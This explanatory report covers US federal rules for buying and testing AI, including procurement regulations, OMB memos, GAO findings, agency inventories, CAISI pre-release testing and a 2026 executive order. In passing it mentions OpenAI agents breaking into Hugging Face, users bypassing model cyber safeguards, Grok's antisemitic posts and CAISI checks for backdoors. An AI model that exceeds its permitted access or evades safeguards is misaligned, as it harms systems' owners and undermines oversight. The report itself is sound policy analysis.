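Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs purchases of commercial products and services. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, issued a rewritten Part 12 on August 14, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12* (2025). Agencies use the new text as a "deviation", an authorized departure from the codified regulation, until formal rulemaking updates the regulation itself. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) counts four of a planned 12 proposed rules in June 2026. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government, does not include Part 12 in its published list of affected parts.

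The government's rewritten text, *FAR Overhaul*, requires agencies to buy commercial products or services whenever available ones meet their needs (section 12.101). Under section 12.105(a), agencies buying products must let contractors use their own quality assurance systems "to the maximum extent practicable" to inspect or test the products before delivery. The rule for services has no such qualification, and officials must "rely on the contractor to accomplish all inspection and testing needed" to ensure that a service meets the contract's requirements before the contractor presents it. Many chatbot subscriptions probably fall under this stricter rule, because officials told GAO that they often buy AI as a service.

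The codified FAR still contains the older wording under another number, *12.208 Contract quality assurance* (2026). Under that section, the contractor's quality assurance system replaces government testing of products before delivery, unless buyers in that market customarily inspect products during manufacture. The rewrite drops this exception, and its use of "practicable" gives officials slightly more discretion. The rule for services has hardly changed.

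Under either version, an agency can still try a chatbot before buying it and grade its answers afterwards, but the seller has to test only what the contract requires.

Under Section 12.107, agencies must generally accept the software license that the vendor offers the public, as long as it is lawful and meets their needs. They generally cannot require technical information that the vendor does not customarily give the public. An agency that wants to see unpublished safety tests can therefore do so only if the vendor shares them voluntarily or the agency negotiates an exception.

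This approach makes sense for a product that thousands of companies already use, since the government would waste money repeating tests those companies have done. Private customers find many faults in chatbots, and vendors fix those faults to keep their business. However, few private customers ask a chatbot to explain disability claims or federal travel rules, so their experience is weak evidence of how it handles those tasks.

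### Fewer occasions to ask for a test

In a larger purchase, officials define what they need, compare offers, negotiate terms and check what arrives. They could ask for a test at any of these stages. For example, officials on the Pentagon's Maven program told GAO that they gave several AI vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger purchases.

Under section 12.200, an agency must first use existing governmentwide contracts if they offer a suitable commercial product. GSA has already negotiated the price and main terms for these catalog orders, so the agency may never hold a competition in which it could test rival chatbots on its own documents. A $1 order is also far below any threshold that would bring closer review. Even outside the catalog, purchases up to $9 million follow simplified procedures that do not require officials to write an evaluation plan or score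 the quotations.

The low price also weakens the case for bargaining. A vendor that charges $1 has little reason to accept an expensive test, and an official can hardly justify spending $50,000 to evaluate a $1 product. In a paper quoted by FedScoop, procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman argues that the real drawbacks, such as dependence on the product, come later, and that agencies' leverage "will not survive renewal". She urged agencies to secure good terms while the promotional prices lasted. The renewals only partly support this argument. Agencies now pay far more than $1, but discounts of 40 and 50 percent suggest that GSA still had some bargaining power.

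GSA sees the low prices as a way for agencies to test chatbots. Laura Stanton, the acting head of its purchasing arm, said agencies had wanted "to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition" (GSA). A year of use by staff could be much more informative than a vendor's demonstration, and an agency that disliked the product could leave at almost no cost. In its buying guide, GSA recommends starting with a small group of users and measuring the results. Agencies don't have to follow this advice, and one that gives all its staff a chatbot without recording the chatbot's errors will learn mainly whether they like it.

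### What M-25-22 asks agencies to do

Memorandum M-25-22, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on April 3, 2025, is the main policy on how civilian agencies buy AI. It applies to contracts first advertised around the start of October 2025 or later, and to contract extensions after that date. All four original OneGov deals were made earlier. Agencies had until December 29, 2025, to update their own policies to match the memorandum.

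According to GAO's summary, agencies' contracts should include terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on a single vendor. OMB also directs agencies to include appropriate testing requirements in their contracts, but it only encourages them to test a product before awarding a contract.

The memo advises agencies that hold an independent evaluation to use test data that resemble what the system will handle in real use, and to keep those data from the vendor. A benefits office could collect 500 old letters, have experienced staff write correct summaries, and compare the chatbot's summaries with theirs. But the memo does not require an independent evaluation, so an agency can comply by running its own test.

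M-25-22 also excludes any common commercial product with embedded AI, "such as a word processor or map navigation system", a phrase from a 2022 law on federal AI. The exclusion spares agencies a special review whenever they buy software with a spelling checker, but it is harder to defend now that a word processor can contain a frontier model.

### What GAO found in 13 purchases

In April 2026, GAO published the broadest study of federal AI buying. It examined 13 acquisitions at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA, along with 44 related contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. The sample was not representative, and most of the contracts predate the $1 deals, but the sample did include USAi, GSA's platform for using several companies' models.

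Agencies acquired some AI because vendors offered it. GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not asked for. GAO notes that this approach can bring agencies new capabilities quickly. But an agency with no AI terms in its contract may face unexpected costs or "model drift", a decline in reliability over time.

Most of the agreements were for services. This can suit AI, because the vendor can continue to monitor and correct a model after delivery. But an acceptance test on the first day covers only the start of the service.

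Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, had trouble deciding how to test. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Commerce, said that no well-defined universal tests exist yet because AI services are too varied and complex. On a Veterans Affairs project to speed up benefits claims, officials struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few technical experts. Maven's early contracts lacked clear requirements, so officials could not hold vendors to their weekly deliveries. Later contracts added performance measures.

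The four agencies did not systematically record what they had learned. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to make mistakes in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months. FEMA had retired the project by February 2026.

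Veterans Affairs also abandoned a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, because the improvement over existing tools did not justify the cost. It kept no record of the lessons, so the teams on its several other AI projects on suicide prevention could not look them up.

GAO recommended that four agencies each require their staff to collect lessons from AI purchases and submit them to a shared GSA repository, and all four agreed. A buyer could then copy a testing clause that had worked elsewhere, but would not have to.

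### Checking for "unbiased AI"

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies not to buy large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, unless they meet two "unbiased AI principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be nonpartisan and not to favor what the order calls "ideological dogmas such as DEI". OMB memo M-26-04, from December 2025, tells agencies how to apply the order.

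The Pentagon issued its own instructions on October 20, 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that offices can adapt. One helps an office choose how much information to request, another lists the documents for bidders to provide, and the third supplies contract language. Buyers must obtain enough information to determine whether a model follows the principles.

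These instructions rely on vendor documents and do not call for an independent test. The Pentagon memo acknowledges that the documents will contain less detail when the seller is further removed from the model's developer. An integrator such as Palantir, for example, may know less about a model's training than the company that built it. Vendor documents can still be useful if they list the questions the vendor asked and the model's scores, because the buyer could then repeat the test, which a general assurance of neutrality would not allow.

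Documents about bias are unlikely to reveal ordinary errors, such as a wrong filing deadline in a letter to a taxpayer. The same is true of the Pentagon's benchmarks for "model objectivity".

### GSA's AI clause

GSA has written a standard contract clause for LLMs. After two rounds of public comment on drafts, it issued the final wording in late September 2026 as a deviation from its own acquisition regulation. The clause took effect on October 19, though contracting officers could use it earlier. Formal rulemaking is still to come. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add the clause to its catalog contracts on November 6.

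The clause gives the government two powers that a normal commercial license might not. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use of the model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the performance problem.

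Vendors must now also report, within seven calendar days, a material change that substantially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the model less accurate. On request, they must supply documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles. The clause overrides any conflicting standard terms from the vendor, including those that users accept by clicking a button.

The clause improves on part 12 by letting an agency test the model without asking the vendor for permission and stop using it if the results are bad. But it does not require the agency to test the model, or the testers to be independent of the purchase. Automated tests will also miss problems that appear only when people use the product.

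*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the June draft, partly because of the unbiased AI principles and possible limits on open-source models. GSA removed most of the language about the principles. Tillipman welcomed the change and called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually".

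The final clause still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that testing for bias is hard to criticize but that this phrase could mean different things to different people. Her objection matters for testing as well as for free speech, because two teams with different ideas of "ideological" could give the same model opposite results, and the vendor could not know which result would lead to a suspension.

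### One model, two ways into an office

Suppose a benefits agency wants help summarizing letters from the public. It could order 300 chatbot accounts from the GSA catalog, or its word processor supplier could add a "Summarize" button in a monthly update, using the same model. Suppose that in both cases the model's summaries leave out an important deadline for one letter in 50.

| | Chatbot from the catalog | New button in the word processor |
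|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Applies to new purchases | Probably does not apply, because the AI is embedded in a common commercial product |
| Unbiased AI principles | The agency must get information from the vendor | Unclear if the agency buys nothing new |
| GSA's AI clause | Applies if it is in the contract | Applies if it is in the contract, the feature is a material one and it handles government data |
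| Security | The service needs authorization | The vendor may only have to give notice of the change |
| Independent test of the summaries | Not required | Not required |

Someone at the agency has to order the chatbot, and M-25-22 encourages that person to test it first. A trial on 500 old letters would probably turn up about ten missing deadlines. Nobody at the agency purchases the button, and staff may start using it the morning it appears. The agency may not discover the missing deadlines until someone loses a benefit.

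GSA's clause narrows this difference because it expressly covers document and productivity tools with LLM features. But older software contracts may not contain it, since contracting officers can decide whether to add it to existing contracts. The clause also stops applying if the government neither requires nor uses the LLM feature, so an agency could avoid the issue by turning the feature off, which would be a reasonable precaution until someone had tested the summaries.

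The separate rules for high-impact AI could require more evaluation if staff began to base decisions on the summaries, because those rules depend on the model's use rather than on how the agency acquired it.

### GSA's own tests and the dispute over Grok

GSA also tests models itself. Officials who run USAi told GAO that they run a set of performance and reliability tests on leading models and track the results over time. They wanted the results before awarding multi-year contracts, partly to see whether new versions justified their often much higher prices. Other agencies can also compare models on USAi, though they now have to pay to use it (Will 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

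GSA's tests of models for USAi are more independent than a vendor's own tests, but GSA also negotiates the discounts and buys the models, so it is testing its own purchases. Its results would be closer to an independent evaluation for an agency considering the same model under a different contract. GAO describes the tests as part of buying for USAi, not as a condition for joining OneGov.

In July 2025 the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X. The next month a coalition that included the consumer group Public Citizen asked the Office of Management and Budget to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that it failed the administration's standards of truthfulness and neutrality. The General Services Administration announced a deal for Grok in September anyway. According to the Dallas Express, the original offer included an upgrade path to versions "aligned" with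 federal security standards, which suggests that the basic version did not meet them.

xAI had apologized for the July posts. It blamed an update to the software around the model, which it said had been active for 16 hours and had made the chatbot echo extremist posts by users. A product for federal workers might not draw on those posts at all. GSA's general case for OneGov is that more vendors mean more choice and competition, and no agency has to order Grok.

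These are fair arguments against a permanent ban, but a test is still needed. If xAI's account is right, testing the underlying model would have missed the fault, and so would testing the whole product a week earlier. A federal buyer would need to test the version its staff will use and repeat the test whenever xAI changes the software around the model.

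## Testing rules for high-impact uses in US civilian agencies

Civilian agencies must test AI before they use it as a main basis for certain decisions about people. This requirement comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21 that Vought issued as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It covers more than the purchasing memo M-25-22 because it also applies to AI that an agency built itself or already had. But each agency decides which of its uses fall under the rules, and its own staff may carry out the review.

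### What counts as high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has legal force or some other substantial effect. The effect can be on people's rights or privacy, health and safety, critical infrastructure, strategic assets such as classified information, or access to things such as housing, jobs and government services. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision.

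The memo lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, face recognition by law enforcement, immigration risk assessments, decisions about benefits, and hiring.

Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, 12 percent of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Government Executive (2026) reports 445 high-impact uses, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. These figures exclude the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

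The memo replaced the Biden administration's March 2024 version but kept many of its requirements. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both versions to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

### The seven minimum practices

An agency with a high-impact use must do seven things:

- **Testing before deployment.** The tests should reflect the results the agency expects in the real world.
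- **An impact assessment.** The agency records the purpose of the AI, its expected benefits, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, and the comments of an independent reviewer.
- **Monitoring.** Staff look for harm, falling performance and changes in how people use the system.
- **Training.** Operators learn to interpret the output and manage its risks.
- **Human oversight.** The system should have a fail-safe where practicable.
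- **Appeals.** People affected by a decision can get a timely human review, when appropriate.
- **Feedback.** Users and the public can comment on the use, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following these practices. They must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply.

An agency that cannot inspect a model must still test it. It can send the model questions and study the answers, or give its test data to the vendor and get the results back. In the second case, the vendor would be testing its own product and could later train the model on the test questions. The memo encourages agencies to guard against such training, but an agency that has handed over its data will find it hard to check whether the vendor has trained on it.

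### How independent is the review?

The reviewer must work "within the agency" and must not have been involved in developing the AI. This does not exclude staff who bought or deployed the system. When an agency buys a finished product, usually nobody on its staff developed it, so a literal reading would let the official who chose the product review it. An agency can appoint someone more detached, such as a statistician from another bureau, but the memo does not require this.

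The reviewer looks for concerns or gaps in the impact assessment but does not have to test anything. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk by signing the assessment, and that official can approve the use despite them. OMB encourages agencies to choose a signing official who is accountable for the program's results. That official knows the work well but may also be the person who most wants the tool.

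The agency itself is also responsible for stopping a use that breaks the rules. Its chief AI officer oversees compliance but also has to promote the adoption of AI. OMB can ask for an agency's records, but the memo contains no procedure for OMB to order a shutdown. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an untested system would probably struggle to sue under the memo alone.

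The public can see an annual inventory of each agency's AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes risk questions for fully deployed high-impact uses. Most of these questions, including those about testing and independent review, are multiple choice, so a reader can learn that an agency tested a system but not how many errors it found. Agencies may withhold entries that the law protects from disclosure, but they may not withhold entries to avoid embarrassment.

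### Ways out of the requirements

| Way out | Who decides | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A finding that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact | An agency official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | The output is not a principal basis for a decision with significant effects |
| Waiver | The chief AI officer | Following a practice would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations |
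| Pilot | The chief AI officer | The trial is limited in scale and duration, and people can opt in or out when possible |
| National security system | The legal definition of such a system | The AI is a component of the system |

The 2025 inventories list 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not, which exempts them from the testing rules. In January 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 46 such uses among its active ones, almost as many as the 51 it classed as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

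One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that gives Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers addresses extracted from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool produces only address data, that this data is not a principal basis for any significant decision, and that officers check the leads before acting. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls this reliance on human review a fallacy.

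DHS has a reasonable point that an ordinary database also supplies addresses, and agencies would waste effort by fully assessing every search tool. But an address can determine which door officers knock on, and an officer who reviews a wrong but plausible address may not notice the mistake. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it can be "really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover ELITE, along with many harmless tools.

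A waiver must apply to a specific system and be based on a written risk assessment. The chief AI officer has to report it to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary where the law allows. In April 2026, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* identified only one waiver in use. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it classed the tool as not high-impact. The small number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency can avoid the same duties with less paperwork by reclassifying a use as not high-impact.

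A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 gives the department's chief AI officer a broader power to waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its ban on improper large-scale surveillance. *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that such a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date. A waiver must still be consistent with government-wide policy, so the directive should not allow DHS to skip the conditions in M-25-21. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center doubts that this requirement will restrain an officer who wants to justify a waiver.

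**Pilots.** In 2026 ICE moved a tool that captures and analyzes license plates from "deployed" back to "pilot", although DHS had listed it as operational since September 2025. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE gave no reason for the change and deleted the entry's answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress". Agencies often need a small trial to learn how a tool performs, but drivers can hardly opt out of having their plates scanned, and OMB sets no maximum length for a pilot.

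Separate policies cover national security systems, including military ones such as Maven. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. The Defense Department must follow the practices for its other systems but does not have to list its individual AI uses, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it complies.

### When a chatbot's use changes

OMB lets agencies report common uses of commercial AI collectively. These uses include drafting documents, summarizing long reports and using AI tools in word processors. Agencies must still report any high-impact use individually, even if it involves the same product.

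Suppose a benefits agency buys a chatbot to summarize policy reports and reasonably classes that use as low-impact. Six months later, a caseworker pastes in a claimant's medical file, asks whether it supports a disability claim and copies the answer into the decision. The model and the contract are the same, but the caseworker is now using the chatbot to help decide who gets a benefit, a use presumed to be high-impact under M-25-21.

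The memo recognizes that a new purpose can make an earlier evaluation misleading, and monitoring is supposed to detect such changes. But agencies have to do this monitoring only for uses they have already classed as high-impact. The minimum practices do not require an agency that classed its chatbot as low-impact to look for the caseworker's new use. The agency could still sample staff prompts, or bar staff from entering case files into the chatbot until it has tested that use.

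Agencies have classified similar products differently. In January 2026, ICE began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés. It classed this use as high-impact but had not finished the testing or impact assessment when the use began. ICE had retired the tool by July. The Department of Energy first classed Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as high-impact, then reversed that classification around the April deadline.

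The problem will grow as general chatbots spread. An OMB official said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. ICE is also planning an assistant that would give its staff secure access to large language models, according to *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (Wilkinson, 2026). No single label will suit such an assistant, because one officer may use it to polish an email and another to assess evidence against a person.

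### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people in the field. An officer photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity document. The app sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems compare them with government records and return possible matches.

DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* classes ICE's use of the app as high-impact and gives May 20, 2025 as the start date. When DHS published the inventory in January 2026, ICE had not finished the pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment or the independent review. The entry also lists monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe and an appeal process as unfinished. Under potential impacts, ICE wrote only that it would identify them during the assessment. OMB's deadline was still more than two months away, but ICE had already been using the app for eight months, too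 late for the testing to find problems before deployment.

ICE also skipped the full privacy impact assessment that DHS policy expects for mobile apps collecting biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. It relied instead on a preliminary privacy threshold analysis, which states that the app collects faces, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent.

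The app shows how a use-based testing duty can go unmet when one agency runs the models and another uses them. ICE states in its entry that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the matching models, which CBP owns and operates with technology from NEC. CBP is better placed to test the models, but ICE's officers decide whom to photograph and what to do about a match. A test on clear passport photos would reveal little about how well the models match pictures taken at night of people who are turning away.

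Larger databases also produce more false matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 10 million comparisons. Searching for one face among 100 million records would then produce about ten false matches on average. ICE would have to test the whole process, from the photograph to the officer's decision, to learn how often the app leads to a wrongful stop or detention.

DHS dated its next update June 12, 2026. In the Mobile Fortify entry, DHS now states that ICE has established "sufficient monitoring protocols" but gives no results or error rate, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). If ICE has finished the impact assessment since January, it did so after officers had used the app for at least eight months. The assessment may also omit whether the app performs worse for some demographic groups,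 an important question for face recognition. The 2024 memo explicitly required agencies to check this, but OMB's 2025 guidance does not repeat the requirement.

*ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to give a face-recognition app that checks immigration status to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. M-25-21 does not bind local police, but sharing the app that widely would probably count as a significant change in the context of use, so ICE would have good reason to reassess the app.

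### What agencies had done by the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance in April 2026. Veterans Affairs had answered the risk questions for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses and had moved four others back to development or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that did not comply.

Other agencies had not finished. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. The General Services Administration's inventory did not sort uses by risk. Five departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and DHS, had not posted updates.

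Unlike its predecessor, M-25-21 has no procedure for extensions. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* reports that OMB gave agencies an extra year for 206 uses under the earlier rules, partly because the agencies had trouble arranging independent evaluations. Many agencies had therefore known about similar requirements for two years. DHS had a better excuse than most agencies because a partial shutdown had limited its operations for more than 50 days.

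The update DHS posted in July filled in most of the missing answers. But CBP downgraded an identity app for travelers without explanation and erased its earlier answers about risk management. ICE disclosed that it had used a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, though the previous inventory had listed the tool as not yet deployed. The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, raised a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards.

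Audits have mostly examined whether agencies report and classify their AI uses correctly, rather than whether the systems work. In February 2026 GAO found that DHS's inventory contained the required information, but did not assess the tools' accuracy. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. The most telling audit since the deadline is the inspector general's June report on the Veterans Affairs chatbot. The department had told FedScoop that it complied with OMB's requirements, but its completed answers for 90 listed uses could not reveal a high-impact use that it had failed to recognize.

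Inventories can also omit uses. DHS's inspector general found in February 2025 that the department had initially left out 66 uses, including ICE's face-recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The FBI's top AI official said the bureau had 139 approved uses, more than twice the number in its public inventory, according to FedScoop's *AI use case inventory*. The FBI may lawfully withhold some uses, but the public cannot tell how many of the missing ones are high-impact.

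### Should testing depend on the use?

The best reason to base testing rules on how a system is used is that the same error can be trivial in one office and serious in another. A chatbot that omits a date from a meeting summary does little harm, but if it omits the date of an injury from a disability claim, someone could lose a pension. The agency using the system has the old cases, experienced staff and appeal records it needs to measure such errors. It can also test the few hundred uses that matter most instead of every product it buys.

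Use-based duties also continue after the purchase. For more than seven years, ICE used its "Hurricane Score" to rate how likely noncitizens living in the community were to disappear while their cases were pending. DHS then retired the tool without explaining why, so the new rules may be unrelated. But a rule that applied only to new contracts would probably never have covered a tool from 2019.

However, if each agency tests for itself, agencies will repeat one another's work, just as offices would without a shared security approval. M-25-21 tells agencies to reuse one another's performance assessments, but in the purchases GAO studied, agencies rarely recorded what they learned. Bowman also warned in Wilkinson's report that a privacy and civil rights review for one mission may not apply when another office adopts the same model for a different mission.

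Agencies also lack the access needed for deeper evaluation. A benefits office can query a chatbot and count its bad summaries, but it cannot examine the model's training or study a version without safeguards. One expert body could examine the model's dangerous capabilities for every agency, while each agency tests the model on its own cases.

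## US government testing before a model's release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department, examines frontier models for dangerous capabilities. It tests a model because a developer is about to release it, whether or not any agency plans to buy it. A second arrangement, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, offers security agencies early access to the most capable models. Both arrangements are formally voluntary for developers.

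### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI cannot demand access to an unreleased model, so it signs agreements with developers. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on May 5, 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. All four companies that received Pentagon prototype agreements in 2025 have now agreed to CAISI testing, though separately from those agreements. Neither Meta nor Nvidia appears in the announcements, though the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* counts both among the US companies developing frontier models.

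The 2026 agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release. Developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testers can then measure an ability directly, without first getting around the model's refusals. But no agency will use that version, so a buyer would also need to know how well the safeguards work in the version it uses.

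By October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behavior, and serves as industry's main government contact for testing. That contact role may help the center obtain models, but it also gives the center a reason to avoid offending the companies that supply them.

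CAISI does not have to publish what it finds. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency on testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The latest assessment on CAISI's page covers GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI did not need an agreement to test that model because anyone could download its weights.

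The center's position weakened in the fall. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the center as a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office.

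CAISI's tests still count as independent, since its staff neither build the models nor buy them for other agencies. Closer ties to the White House could help, because a serious finding would quickly reach people able to act on it. However, the White House also wants agencies to adopt frontier models quickly and has been in open conflict with one of the developers. Scientists who report to it informally and have no published results will find it harder to show that nobody influenced their conclusions.

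### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the leading role to the Treasury, the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They only have to consult Commerce, through NIST. The process works as follows:

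1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners that get early access.

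The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum. It also says that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. Just Security argues that the President would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new law to create such a requirement.

The agencies' detailed framework was due in early August. The White House showed it to selected companies but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models. Various officials, rather than a single office, conduct the review. The government must store the models in high-security environments and log who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release, which makes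 the results more relevant to later users but leaves less time to fix problems.

According to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026), the White House did not let companies photograph or scan the final version of the framework, so they were relying largely on memory. It was still unclear who would review the models. The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

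Keeping the benchmarks secret is reasonable, because publishing them could help developers train for the test and would show attackers which skills the government fears. That does not explain why the definitions, deadlines and procedures have to be secret too. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published by Lawfare in October, lists unresolved matters including the models covered, access to the framework and the sharing of models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

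### Export controls and a limited release

Ten days after signing the order, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It was a version of the more powerful Mythos 5 with reduced capabilities in areas such as cyber and biology. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models (Paul, Weiss, 2026).

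The restriction extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by cutting off every user. According to America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly acted after learning that users could bypass the models' cyber safeguards. Commerce allowed certain trusted partners to regain access on June 26. It lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and access resumed on July 1.

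OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a formal order. On June 26 it opened the model to a small group of partners instead of launching it publicly as planned. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). By July 8 the administration had approved a broad launch.

Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, though the two organizations differ politically. Conner grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the President controlling releases in secret and without a law, with the export controls on Anthropic serving as a threat to everyone else.

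The comparison with licensing fairly describes the pressure on companies, but an ordinary license has published standards and an appeal procedure, which a developer could use to find out why it failed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the June 12 decision rested on an apparent report from Amazon of a way around the safeguards, rather than on a formal test or an agreed threshold. The government therefore stopped a deployment without the kind of evaluation the executive order had just called for.

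Its legal power to do so again is uncertain. Harvard Law Review calls the export regulations a strained fit, partly because the Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. A developer might win in court but lose months of sales while waiting for a ruling.

### What a government buyer learns

A contracting officer at a benefits agency that wants to buy a newly released model may not learn the results of government testing, particularly if they are classified. The executive order lets officials share benchmark assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require them to send the results to purchasing offices. Some security officials probably see CAISI's findings, because CAISI coordinates its evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies.

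An agency does not have to wait for a test result before buying a model, because neither CAISI's agreements nor the order makes testing a condition of purchase. The order also directs CISA to help agencies obtain covered frontier models for cyber defense, where appropriate. Agencies cannot treat a model's release as proof that it passed testing, since the government has published no passing score.

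Coverage also depends on the kind of model.

| Model | CAISI's agreements | The executive order's framework |
|---|---|---|
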